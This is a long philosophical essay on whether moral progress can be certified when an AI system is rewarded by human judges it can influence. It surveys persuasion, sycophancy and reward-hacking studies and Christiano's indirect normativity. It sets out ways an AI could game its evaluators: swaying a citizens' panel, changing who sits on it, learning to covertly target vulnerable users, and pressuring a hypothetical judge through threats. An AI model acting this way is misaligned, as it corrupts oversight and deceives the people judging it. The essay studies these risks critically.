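# Who judges the judges of moral progress when AI can influence them all

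## What does it mean to certify moral progress, and why does each certifier need another?

Moral progress is an improvement in moral beliefs, practices or institutions. The idea was out of favour for much of the twentieth century, but philosophers took it up again from the 1980s. In *Moral progress*, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) survey the work since then and find two camps. Some writers count any morally desirable change as progress. Others, including Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell in the chapter *What Is Moral Progress?*, count only changes that improve people's moral capacities or result from using them, so a tyrant's death from cancer is welcome but isn't progress. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) make a similar point with an architect who alters a plan at random and gets a better house by luck, without making progress as a designer. Identifying progress on this narrower view requires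 finding out how a change came about, as well as comparing society before and after.

Someone has to say whether a given change was an improvement. This has always been hard, and it becomes harder if an AI system stands to gain from the answer and can influence the people who give it.

### One case, and the people who judged it

The abolition of slavery is the standard example of moral progress. *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, a post on the political philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, adapts a line of Lincoln's to say that if abolition was not moral progress, nothing is. Yet even this case is untidy, as *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024) shows for Britain. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 but left some 700,000 people in slavery in the British West Indies. Abolitionists accepted this partly as a tactic, and partly because they expected that ending the trade would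 improve conditions and gradually end slavery itself. By 1823 they had realised that conditions had not improved as they hoped. The Act of 1833 freed children under six, put adults into unpaid "apprenticeship" with their former owners for up to six years, and gave the owners £20 million, 40% of that year's government spending. The people it freed got no compensation. Apprenticeship ended in 1838.

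Abolition would have been hard to grade year by year. A judge in 1807 who gave credit for the expected improvement in conditions would have relied on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. A judge in December 1833 would have had to weigh a promise of freedom against five more years of forced labour and a very large payment to the wrong people.

People at the time did not agree on the direction of change, either. In his *Cornerstone Address* of March 1861, Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, said that the American founders had mostly thought slavery wrong, and that they were mistaken. He called racial inequality a "great physical, philosophical, and moral truth" that was slow to win acceptance, as the discoveries of Galileo and Harvey had been. He was claiming moral progress by correcting what he saw as the founders' error. The historian Christopher Brown says in Asterisk's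 *Making Sense of Moral Change* that people found ways to justify particular systems of slavery, sometimes even as an advance on an earlier system.

So the fact that people sincerely call a change progress doesn't settle much. One needs a standard, and the literature has several candidates.

One possible certifier of moral progress is moral fact. Moral realists hold, roughly, that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, and that progress means getting closer to them. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares this with mathematics, where a correct proof holds whether a human or a machine finds it. But mathematicians largely agree on how to check a proof, while moral philosophers don't even agree that there are moral facts to check against. Michael Huemer argues that realism best explains why so many societies have recently moved in a liberal direction. Critics cited by Sauer and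 colleagues reply that liberal norms spread because they are attractive and help people cooperate, which would be true even if there were no moral facts.

Another candidate is the verdict of an idealised judge, a hypothetical person who is better informed and reasons better than anyone real. No such person exists, so somebody has to work out what the verdict would be.

Others judge a moral change by the process that produced it. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, proposes this in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023) as a way to identify progress without assuming the answer one prefers. If a society changed its norms through learning, for instance by reducing bias or trying out new ways of living, that is some reason to believe the result is better. She also argues, in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), that moral biases are more likely to be corrected when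 everyone affected can help construct and interpret these experiments in living. Hanno Sauer objects to Rahel Jaeggi's stronger view that progress simply is a kind of learning process. In *Trust the Process* (2025), he points out that the officials who planned the Holocaust at the Wannsee Conference also learned from experience and solved the problem they had set themselves. Judging whether a process is good therefore requires some independent standard of goodness, so the procedural approach still depends on a substantive one.

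Finally, there are indicators, such as total happiness, infant mortality, or Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities that governments should secure for their citizens. Researchers can measure some of these quite well, but someone still has to choose the indicators and decide what to do when one improves and another worsens.

All of these standards still need a judge of value, meaning any person, group, text, procedure or machine whose verdict settles, for some purpose, whether something is better or worse. Even a moral realist needs someone to judge what the moral facts imply about a particular country in a particular year.

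The choice of judge can also decide the verdict. Sauer stresses this when he discusses the common remark that "they" thought slavery was fine in the American South two centuries ago. The remark leaves out the slaves and the many Southerners who wanted abolition. In the spirit of John Stuart Mill, he suggests asking people who have tried both arrangements which they prefer. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. France is an awkward case, since it abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. One could reasonably reply that nobody asked the people France re-enslaved, but then the result of the test depends on whom one asks.

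### The citizens' panel

Some researchers are already trying to build moral progress into AI. *ProgressGym* (2024), for example, proposes "progress alignment", which uses historical data to try to make AI systems follow moral progress instead of keeping today's values fixed.

Suppose a government runs a capable AI system that drafts policy, advises ministries and answers the public's questions. Every December, a panel of a hundred citizens judges whether society has improved morally over the year and gives a score between −10 and 10. Engineers use that score as the system's reward, adjusting the system to do more of whatever tends to produce high scores. The panel is a certifier, a judge of value whose verdict serves as official proof that moral progress has occurred.

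The arrangement is attractive because the engineers needn't write down a theory of morality or know in advance how a society gets better. Panels of this general sort are also plausible. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) discusses "jury learning", which models several evaluators separately without averaging away their disagreements, and the Habermas Machine, a system for approximating democratic deliberation. LaCroix asks of all such methods whose values count and who evaluates success.

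There are three ways for the system to raise its score:

- It can improve society, say by finding a policy that ends some widespread cruelty.
- It can change the panel's minds, so that the same society looks better to them.
- It can change who sits on the panel, or how officials read the panel's verdict. A small shift in the recruitment rules might do it, or a new convention for turning "better in some ways, worse in others" into a number.

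British abolitionists did all of these things. They worked to end slavery, to change opinion about it, and to change who sat in the House of Commons. Some of the people they moved were unlikely. John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", had traded in slaves as a sea captain without moral scruple. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to look back on this with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to seriously challenge the trade. In the 1832 election, Baker recounts, campaigners asked candidates to pledge support for immediate abolition, and over 200 who took the pledge won seats. Electoral reform had meanwhile removed most of the "rotten boroughs" through which planters used to place their allies in Parliament. These changes in Parliament's membership were part of the reason its verdict on slavery changed.

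Few people now regret any of that, so influencing a judge can't always be wrong. The worry about the AI system is narrower: it gets the same reward whichever route it takes, so the engineers can't tell from the score which one it took.

### What happens to a score under pressure

How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for ways to raise its score, including ways that do not serve the score's purpose. A weak system that tries a few policies will probably never find a way to sway the panel, but a strong one searches far more widely. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar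 form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind the law. The simplest needs no manipulation. Let the panel's score be M = G + e, where G is the real improvement and e is the panel's error. Choosing the years with the highest M favours years in which e happened to be high. If G and e both follow a normal distribution around zero with equal spread, a year that scores 8 has an expected real improvement of only 4. A second mechanism is that extreme scores may come from conditions in which the panel's judgement, reliable enough in ordinary years, no longer tracks real improvement. A third is interference with the measure itself, as when a teacher changes the grades and the pupils learn nothing. Incentives encourage this, as in the well-known (and possibly invented)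 story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

None of this requires the system to have bad intentions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that the gap between score and true quality widens with optimization pressure, and it treats that gap as a property of the evaluator. On this view, an easily swayed panel is a flaw in the set-up even if no system has yet exploited it.

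Scores do not always fail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results on what happens as selection becomes extreme. If very large real improvements are more common than very large errors, selecting harder on the score keeps doing good. If large errors are more common, selecting harder can become useless and, in the worst cases, harmful. Nobody has measured which of these holds for a citizens' panel. But there is some reason to fear the bad case, because a society can only improve so much in a year, while a hundred people's opinions might move a long way in a week.

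In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes, such as "maximise the score that the panel returns". Under their conditions, almost any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They define catastrophe as a result below a threshold that is no higher than what a policy chosen in complete ignorance could achieve. To specify a safe objective, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. This is a theorem about a model, and its conditions may not hold in practice. In the same model, the imperfect objective yields valuable outcomes if the agent's capabilities are held to the right level.

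### Moving the weak point

The obvious remedy is to put the panel out of the system's reach. The government could house the panel's members in a secluded building throughout their service, with no screens and no contact with anyone who uses the system. The panel would then be an insulated judge, meaning one set up so that the AI it is assessing cannot act on it directly.

But other people compile the dossier that tells the members what happened during the year, run the lottery that picks them, decide whom to excuse, and turn their discussion into a number. A single score a year is also very little to train a system on, so the engineers would probably want a model that predicts what the panel would say about thousands of smaller cases. Developers already do something similar when they train AI on human feedback. As Marklund and colleagues describe, they commonly fit a neural network to people's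 choices and infer the reward from the network. If the engineers did this with the panel, the system's reward would come from the model of the panel, and the system could gain as much from a flaw in the model as from a flaw in the panel.

Insulating a judge relocates the weak point to whoever models, selects or interprets that judge. Even if a panel is perfectly honest and well protected throughout, the AI system, or a policy it recommended, can still affect which events reach the panel's dossier or which citizens are free to serve on it.

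The government might respond by appointing an auditor to check the dossier, the lottery and the model. But someone has to choose her, and she works from records that others keep. If the system's reward now depends on her approval, the system gains by influencing her or the people who supply the records. If the government isolates her too, someone has to carry evidence to her and bring back her findings. The Roman poet Juvenal raised a similar problem when he asked who will guard the guards.

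Set out in steps, the regress runs as follows:

1. A certificate of moral progress is worth no more than the reliability of the certifier who issues it.
2. An AI system whose reward depends on the certifier's verdict gains when the verdict moves in its favour, whether or not society has improved.
3. Insulation can stop the system from acting on the certifier directly, but the verdict still passes through whoever models, selects or interprets the certifier.
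4. The system can influence those parties too, and gains by it for the reason given in premise 2.
5. The certificate is therefore worth no more than their reliability, so someone has to certify them.
6. Whoever does so is another certifier, to whom premises 1 to 5 apply in turn.

The conclusion is that every certificate of moral progress needs another, without end. If a certificate also counts for nothing until the whole series is complete, which the premises do not establish, then nobody can ever certify that an AI system able to influence all the judges has made society morally better.

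## How far does AI influence on moral judgement reach?

The regress depends on the factual claim in Premise 4 that an AI system can influence whoever models, selects or interprets the panel, and on the same claim about every later auditor. If one auditor were beyond the system's influence, the checking could stop with her. Psychologists and AI researchers have run many experiments that bear on this, though they designed none of them to test a regress.

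An AI system could influence a judge by arguing with her or by controlling what information reaches her. Mass use of AI could also change the shared language and norms that everyone uses to judge, including people who never use a chatbot, though this would happen much more slowly. Nearly all the experiments study arguing.

### Arguing about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults chat by text with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. After a chat of about nine minutes, opinions were on average 9.4 points further towards the model's side than in a control group. Giving the model details about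 the person added less than half a point. Of the instructions tested, telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

AI is more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, each with a plan published beforehand, in which AI and humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points on the same kind of scale. It beat professional canvassers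 by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

Speed seems to explain much of AI's advantage over the debaters. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead disappeared, even though the debaters had by then had eight hours of coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people's views shifted, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell the two apart, and their sense that a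 partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

This is bad news for a citizens' panel that gets a flood of claims about the past year's reforms. But an auditor with a month to investigate, a library and a colleague arguing the other side is in quite a different position from someone answering an online survey for about £12 an hour, and these experiments didn't include any such auditors.

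### Moral judgements

Whether Britain should adopt a policy is partly a question of fact, so an AI system can change someone's answer by supplying facts. It's less obvious that AI can change judgements of right and wrong in the same way.

Early evidence comes from a study of a famous dilemma, whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that will otherwise kill five people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed people ChatGPT's advice before asking for their own judgement. ChatGPT had advised both for and against pushing when the researchers worded the question differently. Among participants who read advice in favour of pushing, 63% thought it was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it. Participants knew the advice came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much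 it influenced them.

The same researchers then repeated the test with 1,269 people in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) and found almost the same split, 70% against 27%. For some participants they removed ChatGPT's reasoning and left only the recommendation, which made no significant difference (77% against 23%). Attributing the advice to an unnamed "moral advisor" made no significant difference either.

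These gaps are large, but every group got advice for one side or the other, so the gaps compare people given opposite advice and don't show how far anyone moved from their original view. ChatGPT's answers also date from December 2022, soon after its release, and Krügel and his co-authors note that it later stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas instead. In one, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In one experiment, 490 people answered before and after getting advice from a chatbot, and their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale. It didn't matter whether the chatbot had earlier given sensible advice or had recommended interpretive dance for managing lazy colleagues.

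A further experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for AI advice that always favoured the selfish option. Good reasons moved people no more than a recommendation that merely restated the dilemma, and across the two groups answers shifted by about 8 points towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons (the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated) shifted answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI moral advice when it seems good enough, and that obvious nonsense puts them off.

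If that is right, moral and political persuasion may work differently. Political opinions moved with the volume of information, whereas moral judgements moved about as far on a recommendation alone. In that case, we can't infer from a policy experiment how far the same system would shift a moral verdict, and the shift could be larger or smaller. The panel's task involves both information and moral judgement, since members need facts about the year and then have to weigh them.

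*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's influence on moral judgement lasts, using 53 young volunteers in Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of these cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and others with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot raised low ratings by about 1.25 points and lowered high ones by about 0.5, and these changes were still present two weeks later. Views on how severely to punish the same acts shifted much less consistently.

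The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice, so it is hard to separate the chatbot's influence from this drift. Ratings of the comparison cases stayed stable, but they started near the middle on average, so their stability doesn't show whether drift explains the change. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses excluded this explanation. Because the sample was so small, it would be worth repeating the experiment with the chatbot pushing ratings in both directions from every starting point.

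Other results suggest that AI's influence has limits. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice was about as influential as an expert's, but that it did not change some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes how people also say they distrust machines on moral questions, though that distrust may not protect them much. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human advisers more but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice.

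### Flattery

A panel that judges whether its own society has improved is close to judging its own conduct, so evidence about flattery is relevant too. In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise its users excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. When members of a Reddit forum had voted that a poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

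Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, telling people that the reply came from a human instead of an AI made no significant difference to either outcome.

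The comparison model was less ready to take the participant's side, so part of the gap may come from its pushback and not from flattery. The quarrels were also fairly mild. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, partly so that people's beliefs could change.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

In most of these experiments, researchers told an AI system to persuade or flatter. The regress depends on a more worrying case, in which an AI system learns during training to influence the judge because doing so increases its reward.

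In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else, which made their manipulation and deception harder to detect.

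On a panel of a hundred, two members who went from −10 to 10 would raise the average score by 0.4. An inspector who sampled a few of the system's conversations with members would probably see nothing wrong. However, the vulnerable users in this experiment were simulated, so the experiment is evidence of what training on approval can produce, not of how many real people would be fooled.

Later work with real people partly fills the gap. Participants in the sycophancy experiments rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again. Cheng and colleagues infer that developers can amplify sycophancy by training models on users' positive feedback. That is a fairly short step from their results, but they didn't test it by training a model on their participants' ratings.

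The 2025 persuasion experiments come closer to the citizens' panel. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. They then had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Among openly available models, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Among commercial models, the gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points. The chatbots already had instructions to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show whether selection would lead them to persuade people unprompted.

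### What people see, and the terms they judge in

Conversation with AI is also the easiest route of influence to block by insulating a panel. A secluded panel is still exposed to AI influence through its dossier, and AI may have affected how the members thought before they arrived. There is much less experimental evidence on these two routes than on conversation.

The evidence that AI could influence moral judgement by controlling information is mostly indirect. Claims persuade people whether or not they're accurate, and people are poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so whoever supplies the claims has some power over the verdict. Omission may also matter. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a quarrel or to consider that person's point of view. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that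 companies could skew public debate by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for. But participants in all of these experiments could return to their usual sources as soon as the session ended. None of the experiments controlled what people read for months and then asked them for a verdict on the year, which is roughly what a compromised dossier would do to the panel.

The idea that AI slowly changes moral norms is still a conjecture. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises the possibility that a system handling about a billion messages a day could affect a whole society's morality if its answers lean consistently one way. Advice split about evenly for and against, as ChatGPT's was on the bridge dilemma, would sway individuals without changing the average judgement much.

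The closest thing to evidence is a study that Teng and colleagues cite, in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning about the bias. The study found an effect on individual users, whereas the conjecture is about a culture. The conjecture would be hard to test because researchers would need a comparable society that didn't use the same systems. If it is true, secluding the panel can't remove the habits of thought that members bring with them, and the auditor would probably share those habits. The habits would be a common cause, meaning one influence that makes several judges err together, so the judges' agreement would prove little.

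### Reasons to expect less

Four of the measurements include a later check, and most of them show steep decline.

| Study | What changed | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | Full effect of a GPT-4o chat | 36–42% of it left after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 and 0.4 points after 5–10 months |
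| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Gifts to charity | About 21p of £1 for AI | No detectable effect after 4.5 months |
| Teng and colleagues, 2026 | High immorality ratings | Down 0.5 on a nine-point scale | Down 0.7 after two weeks |

The human persuaders' effect of 0.4 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so AI's effect outlasted theirs. But 1.9 points out of 100 after most of a year is still small. If a panel's verdict moved by the same share of its scale, which is a big assumption, a conversation in spring would shift the December score by about 0.4 points, and one just before the vote would shift it by about 2.6.

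The fading of AI's influence is less reassuring than it might be, because the panel votes on a known date and its score stands even if members return to their earlier views in January. Fading does protect judges who deliberate for a long time or vote more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect is an open question.

Most of the experiments also dealt with views that people hold loosely. The debaters in the 2026 experiments chose the ten policy stances because they expected to argue them well. The moral cases included one about a laptop, one about a badly chosen promotion and some low-stakes quarrels. People who initially opposed a policy did shift towards it, and AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who were less favourable to the position at the start. But opposing a policy in a survey is very different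 from being convinced that slavery is wrong, and none of these experiments shows that a chatbot could talk someone out of a conviction like that.

The persuasion experiments differed from ordinary life because participants had agreed to take part and were paid to hold a long text conversation with a stranger or a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that an AI system may not be able to reach the people it is supposed to persuade. This seems a strong objection to applying the results to the general public, but it is weaker for the people in the regress. A civil servant who compiles the dossier with the help of the same AI system that drafts policy will have long, information-heavy exchanges with it as part of the job.

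### Reachable and controlled

"Every judge" could mean that an AI system can shift any judge's verdict somewhat, or that it can get whatever verdict it needs from any of them. The experiments give a fair amount of support to the weaker claim, at least for people who talk to the system. AI was more persuasive than humans by a statistically clear margin in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, and its lead shrank only a little among people who knew more about the issue (from 7.0 points to 5.4). These are group averages, so they don't show that every individual changes their view.

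In this literature, AI's influence on moral judgement falls well short of control. Among people who began by opposing a policy, slightly under half (48%) supported it after talking to AI. When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger off the bridge and gave its reasons, 30% of people still declined to call it right. No experiment pitted an AI system against a professional auditor who had time, a stake in the result and access to independent evidence.

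The regress argument can use the weaker claim, but it then proves less. If the system can move a score by a point or two for reasons unrelated to real improvement, the score is less reliable and should carry less weight. It would be worthless only if the system could move it more or less at will. Even the weaker claim rests mainly on inference for judges the system can't talk to, because the system would have to influence them through control of information and slow changes in norms.

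## If the judge is a model of an idealised person, who controls the model?

Every judge in those experiments was a real person who could read what an AI system wrote. One way to protect a verdict on moral progress is to leave it to an idealised judge, who is only hypothetical and so can't be persuaded, flattered or bribed. This protection is about as thorough as possible, because even a secluded panel has to read a dossier.

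Philosophers have used idealised judges for decades, mostly to explain what makes something right or good. Using one to certify moral progress also requires someone to find out what the judge would say.

### Ideal observers and extrapolated wishes

The standard version in ethics comes from Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On Firth's view, calling an act right roughly means that an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The observer's knowledge is limited to non-moral facts because defining rightness by the reactions of someone who already knew what was right would be circular.

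Full-information accounts apply a similar idea to one person's good. According to Peter Railton, what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to want in your actual situation. A man who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin wants to drink it, but his informed self would want him not to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, extended the idea to everyone in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act where these improved wishes agree, but it is an open question whether they would. Commenters on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* discuss whether a Catholic's extrapolated wishes would be acceptable to someone who thinks only pleasure matters, and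 one doubts that Catholicism would survive the extrapolation.

These proposals for AI are forms of indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible world w a number:

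U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

The AI then takes whichever action has the highest expected U. Most versions of the formula leave the phrase "idealised process of reflection" vague, which makes the formula vague too.

### A person, a computer and a number

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, tried to replace the vague words with a definition. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, described the result as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it was an adequate solution. The definition works roughly as follows:

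1. Researchers record one person in detail, including what she sees, how she responds and images of her brain.
2. They define H as the simplest mathematical model that fits the recording. "Simplest" means, more or less, the shortest computer program.
3. They define T, an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and speed, and connect H to it.
4. H uses T to think for as long as she likes about what should happen in the real world.
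5. When she has finished, H enters a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano says H would probably begin by using the computing power to make herself a very pleasant place to work. He expects she would also want company, which she could get by copying herself, adding models of other people, or simulating whole worlds like Earth and recruiting from them. The group could then spend centuries on moral philosophy.

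Nobody has to run the process that defines U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. An AI could still have sensible beliefs about U, just as people do. Christiano argues that if we can tell that H would give a low number to a world in which the AI tortures people, then an AI that reasons as well as we do can tell that too.

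If the answer is a mathematical fact, lobbying can't change it, so H seems completely insulated from outside influence.

### Influencing someone who doesn't exist

In the last step, however, it is unclear how anything the AI does could make U higher, since U is a fixed mathematical quantity. Christiano answers that H can simulate the AI, watch how it reasons and choose her number accordingly. An AI that behaves well then gets a higher number because H has, in effect, seen it behave well.

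But then H's verdict depends on the AI. One participant in the discussion worried that the AI could use this dependence to make H choose an easily satisfied goal, and called this a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole. The AI could do so without sending H a message. If H works out that the AI would cause trouble under every goal except an easy one, she may choose the easy one. In the same way, a child who reliably screams on long walks affects her parents' holiday plans even if she is asleep when they make them.

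Another participant replied that the process should take no input from the AI and should deliver its result blind. He called this the reverse of the usual advice to keep a dangerous AI in a box, since here the people are inside the box and must keep the AI out. On this view, H shouldn't run a copy of the AI for the same reason she shouldn't run any other dangerous program. But H would have to follow this rule herself, because the definition doesn't enforce it. Others expected that she and her colleagues might relax the rule once they felt they understood enough.

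The reply seems right, but it protects only part of the judge's work. H can write a general standard without knowing anything about the AI, but whoever applies that standard to decide whether a particular AI made a particular year better, whether H or someone else, has to find out what the AI did.

Threats are another possible route. *An argument against indirect normativity* reports that Christiano accepted a further objection as serious. The post doesn't state the objection, because it rests on a topic the website had banned, but the replies are largely about blackmail. The worry appears to be that a powerful agent can threaten someone who reasons carefully enough about it, even if the two never meet. One reply was that H's team could notice this danger as well as anyone, and could refuse to bargain until they understood it. The insulation would then again depend on H's good sense.

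H is safe from ordinary bribes, but she may have interests that conflict with ours. Christiano notes that someone who found herself with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that she was hypothetical, and might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another participant points out that if the simulated people turn out to be partly selfish, they could direct the AI to benefit them instead of us.

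### What the builders decide

Even if H never thinks about the AI, her verdict still depends on decisions by real people, whom an AI system can influence.

They have to choose whom to record, and when. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on how they compete for status, and that some people may want to fix their views against further reflection because of their social position. A recording would capture the effects of those pressures, and of AI. If the person talked to a chatbot every day for a year before the recording, H begins her centuries of reflection with whatever habits she picked up from it.

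Modelling a person with the simplest program that reproduces their behaviour has hidden risks. Christiano (2011) explains in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the laws of the universe have a short description, that program may describe the whole universe, and we would learn nothing from it about that person in particular. He saw a similar problem if another agent is simulating the person. The model might then describe the simulator, which could presumably have its own reasons for choosing what the simulated person says next.

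Less exotic choices matter too. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the model should get hungry. Its author finds that hunger makes him less charitable and worse at thinking, which is a reason to leave it out. But being able to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of why people care about others. Leaving hunger out to simplify the program would therefore also be an ethical decision. The post raises the same problem with the length of the simulation. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has useful intuitions about how many centuries a simulated brain should run.

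Christiano later gave a reasonable answer to the worry that small modelling errors would ruin everything. He argued that a slightly broken model of a mind makes bad predictions, so observations of the real person quickly rule it out. This should work for ordinary behaviour, because researchers could compare H's answers with the real woman's over an afternoon or even a few years. But the answers that matter are the ones H gives after a thousand years of reflection, and researchers could never check those against hers.

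The conditions of reflection could also change H in unintended ways. One participant in the 2012 discussion suggested that if Christiano were kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer a moral question, then after ten years he might be resentful or mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H's unlimited computer would let her make a much nicer life. The participant then worried that H might instead invent an attractive companion and never answer the question. Another participant thought it far too hard for one person to found a society of simulated minds while keeping everyone's values, including her own, from drifting.

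Finally, no real computer could run H and T to the end, so we would have only an estimate of U. One critic tested Christiano's argument about torture by imagining that the definition contained only an encrypted fingerprint of the brain data. The definition would still pick out the same H, and we could still guess that she opposes torture, but the AI couldn't work this out from the definition alone. A precise standard therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI can tell what meets it.

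The danger of a bad estimate depends on how the AI uses it. Christiano proposes an AI whose goal is U itself. Such an AI has no reason to distort its estimate of U, because a wrong estimate would make it worse at achieving that goal. But if engineers train a system by rewarding it with an estimate of U, its reward rises whenever the estimate does, whether or not U has risen. Developers currently train AI systems on computed rewards, so a real version of the scheme would probably work this second way unless someone finds a way to give an AI the defined goal directly. Its weak points would then be the program that produces the estimate and the people who maintain that program.

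*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects to handing the problem to simulated people. It proposes using neuroscience to identify the procedure humans use to make decisions, then improving that procedure by its own criteria. This avoids the simulated society but makes the modelling harder. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal which choices reflect what a person wants and which are mistakes. Someone who doesn't save money may value the future but have poor self-control, or may not care much about the future. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably settle such cases, so the modeller has to assume something about what counts as a mistake.

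### Which idealisation?

Better scanners and more careful engineers might fix these problems. Several philosophers have argued that there is also a problem of principle, because "fully informed" doesn't pick out a single judge.

David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that people may react differently to the same facts depending on how they take them in. A table of deaths in a famine and a film of one family in it could be equally accurate and still leave someone with different desires. Requiring that the person be fully informed doesn't settle which to use.

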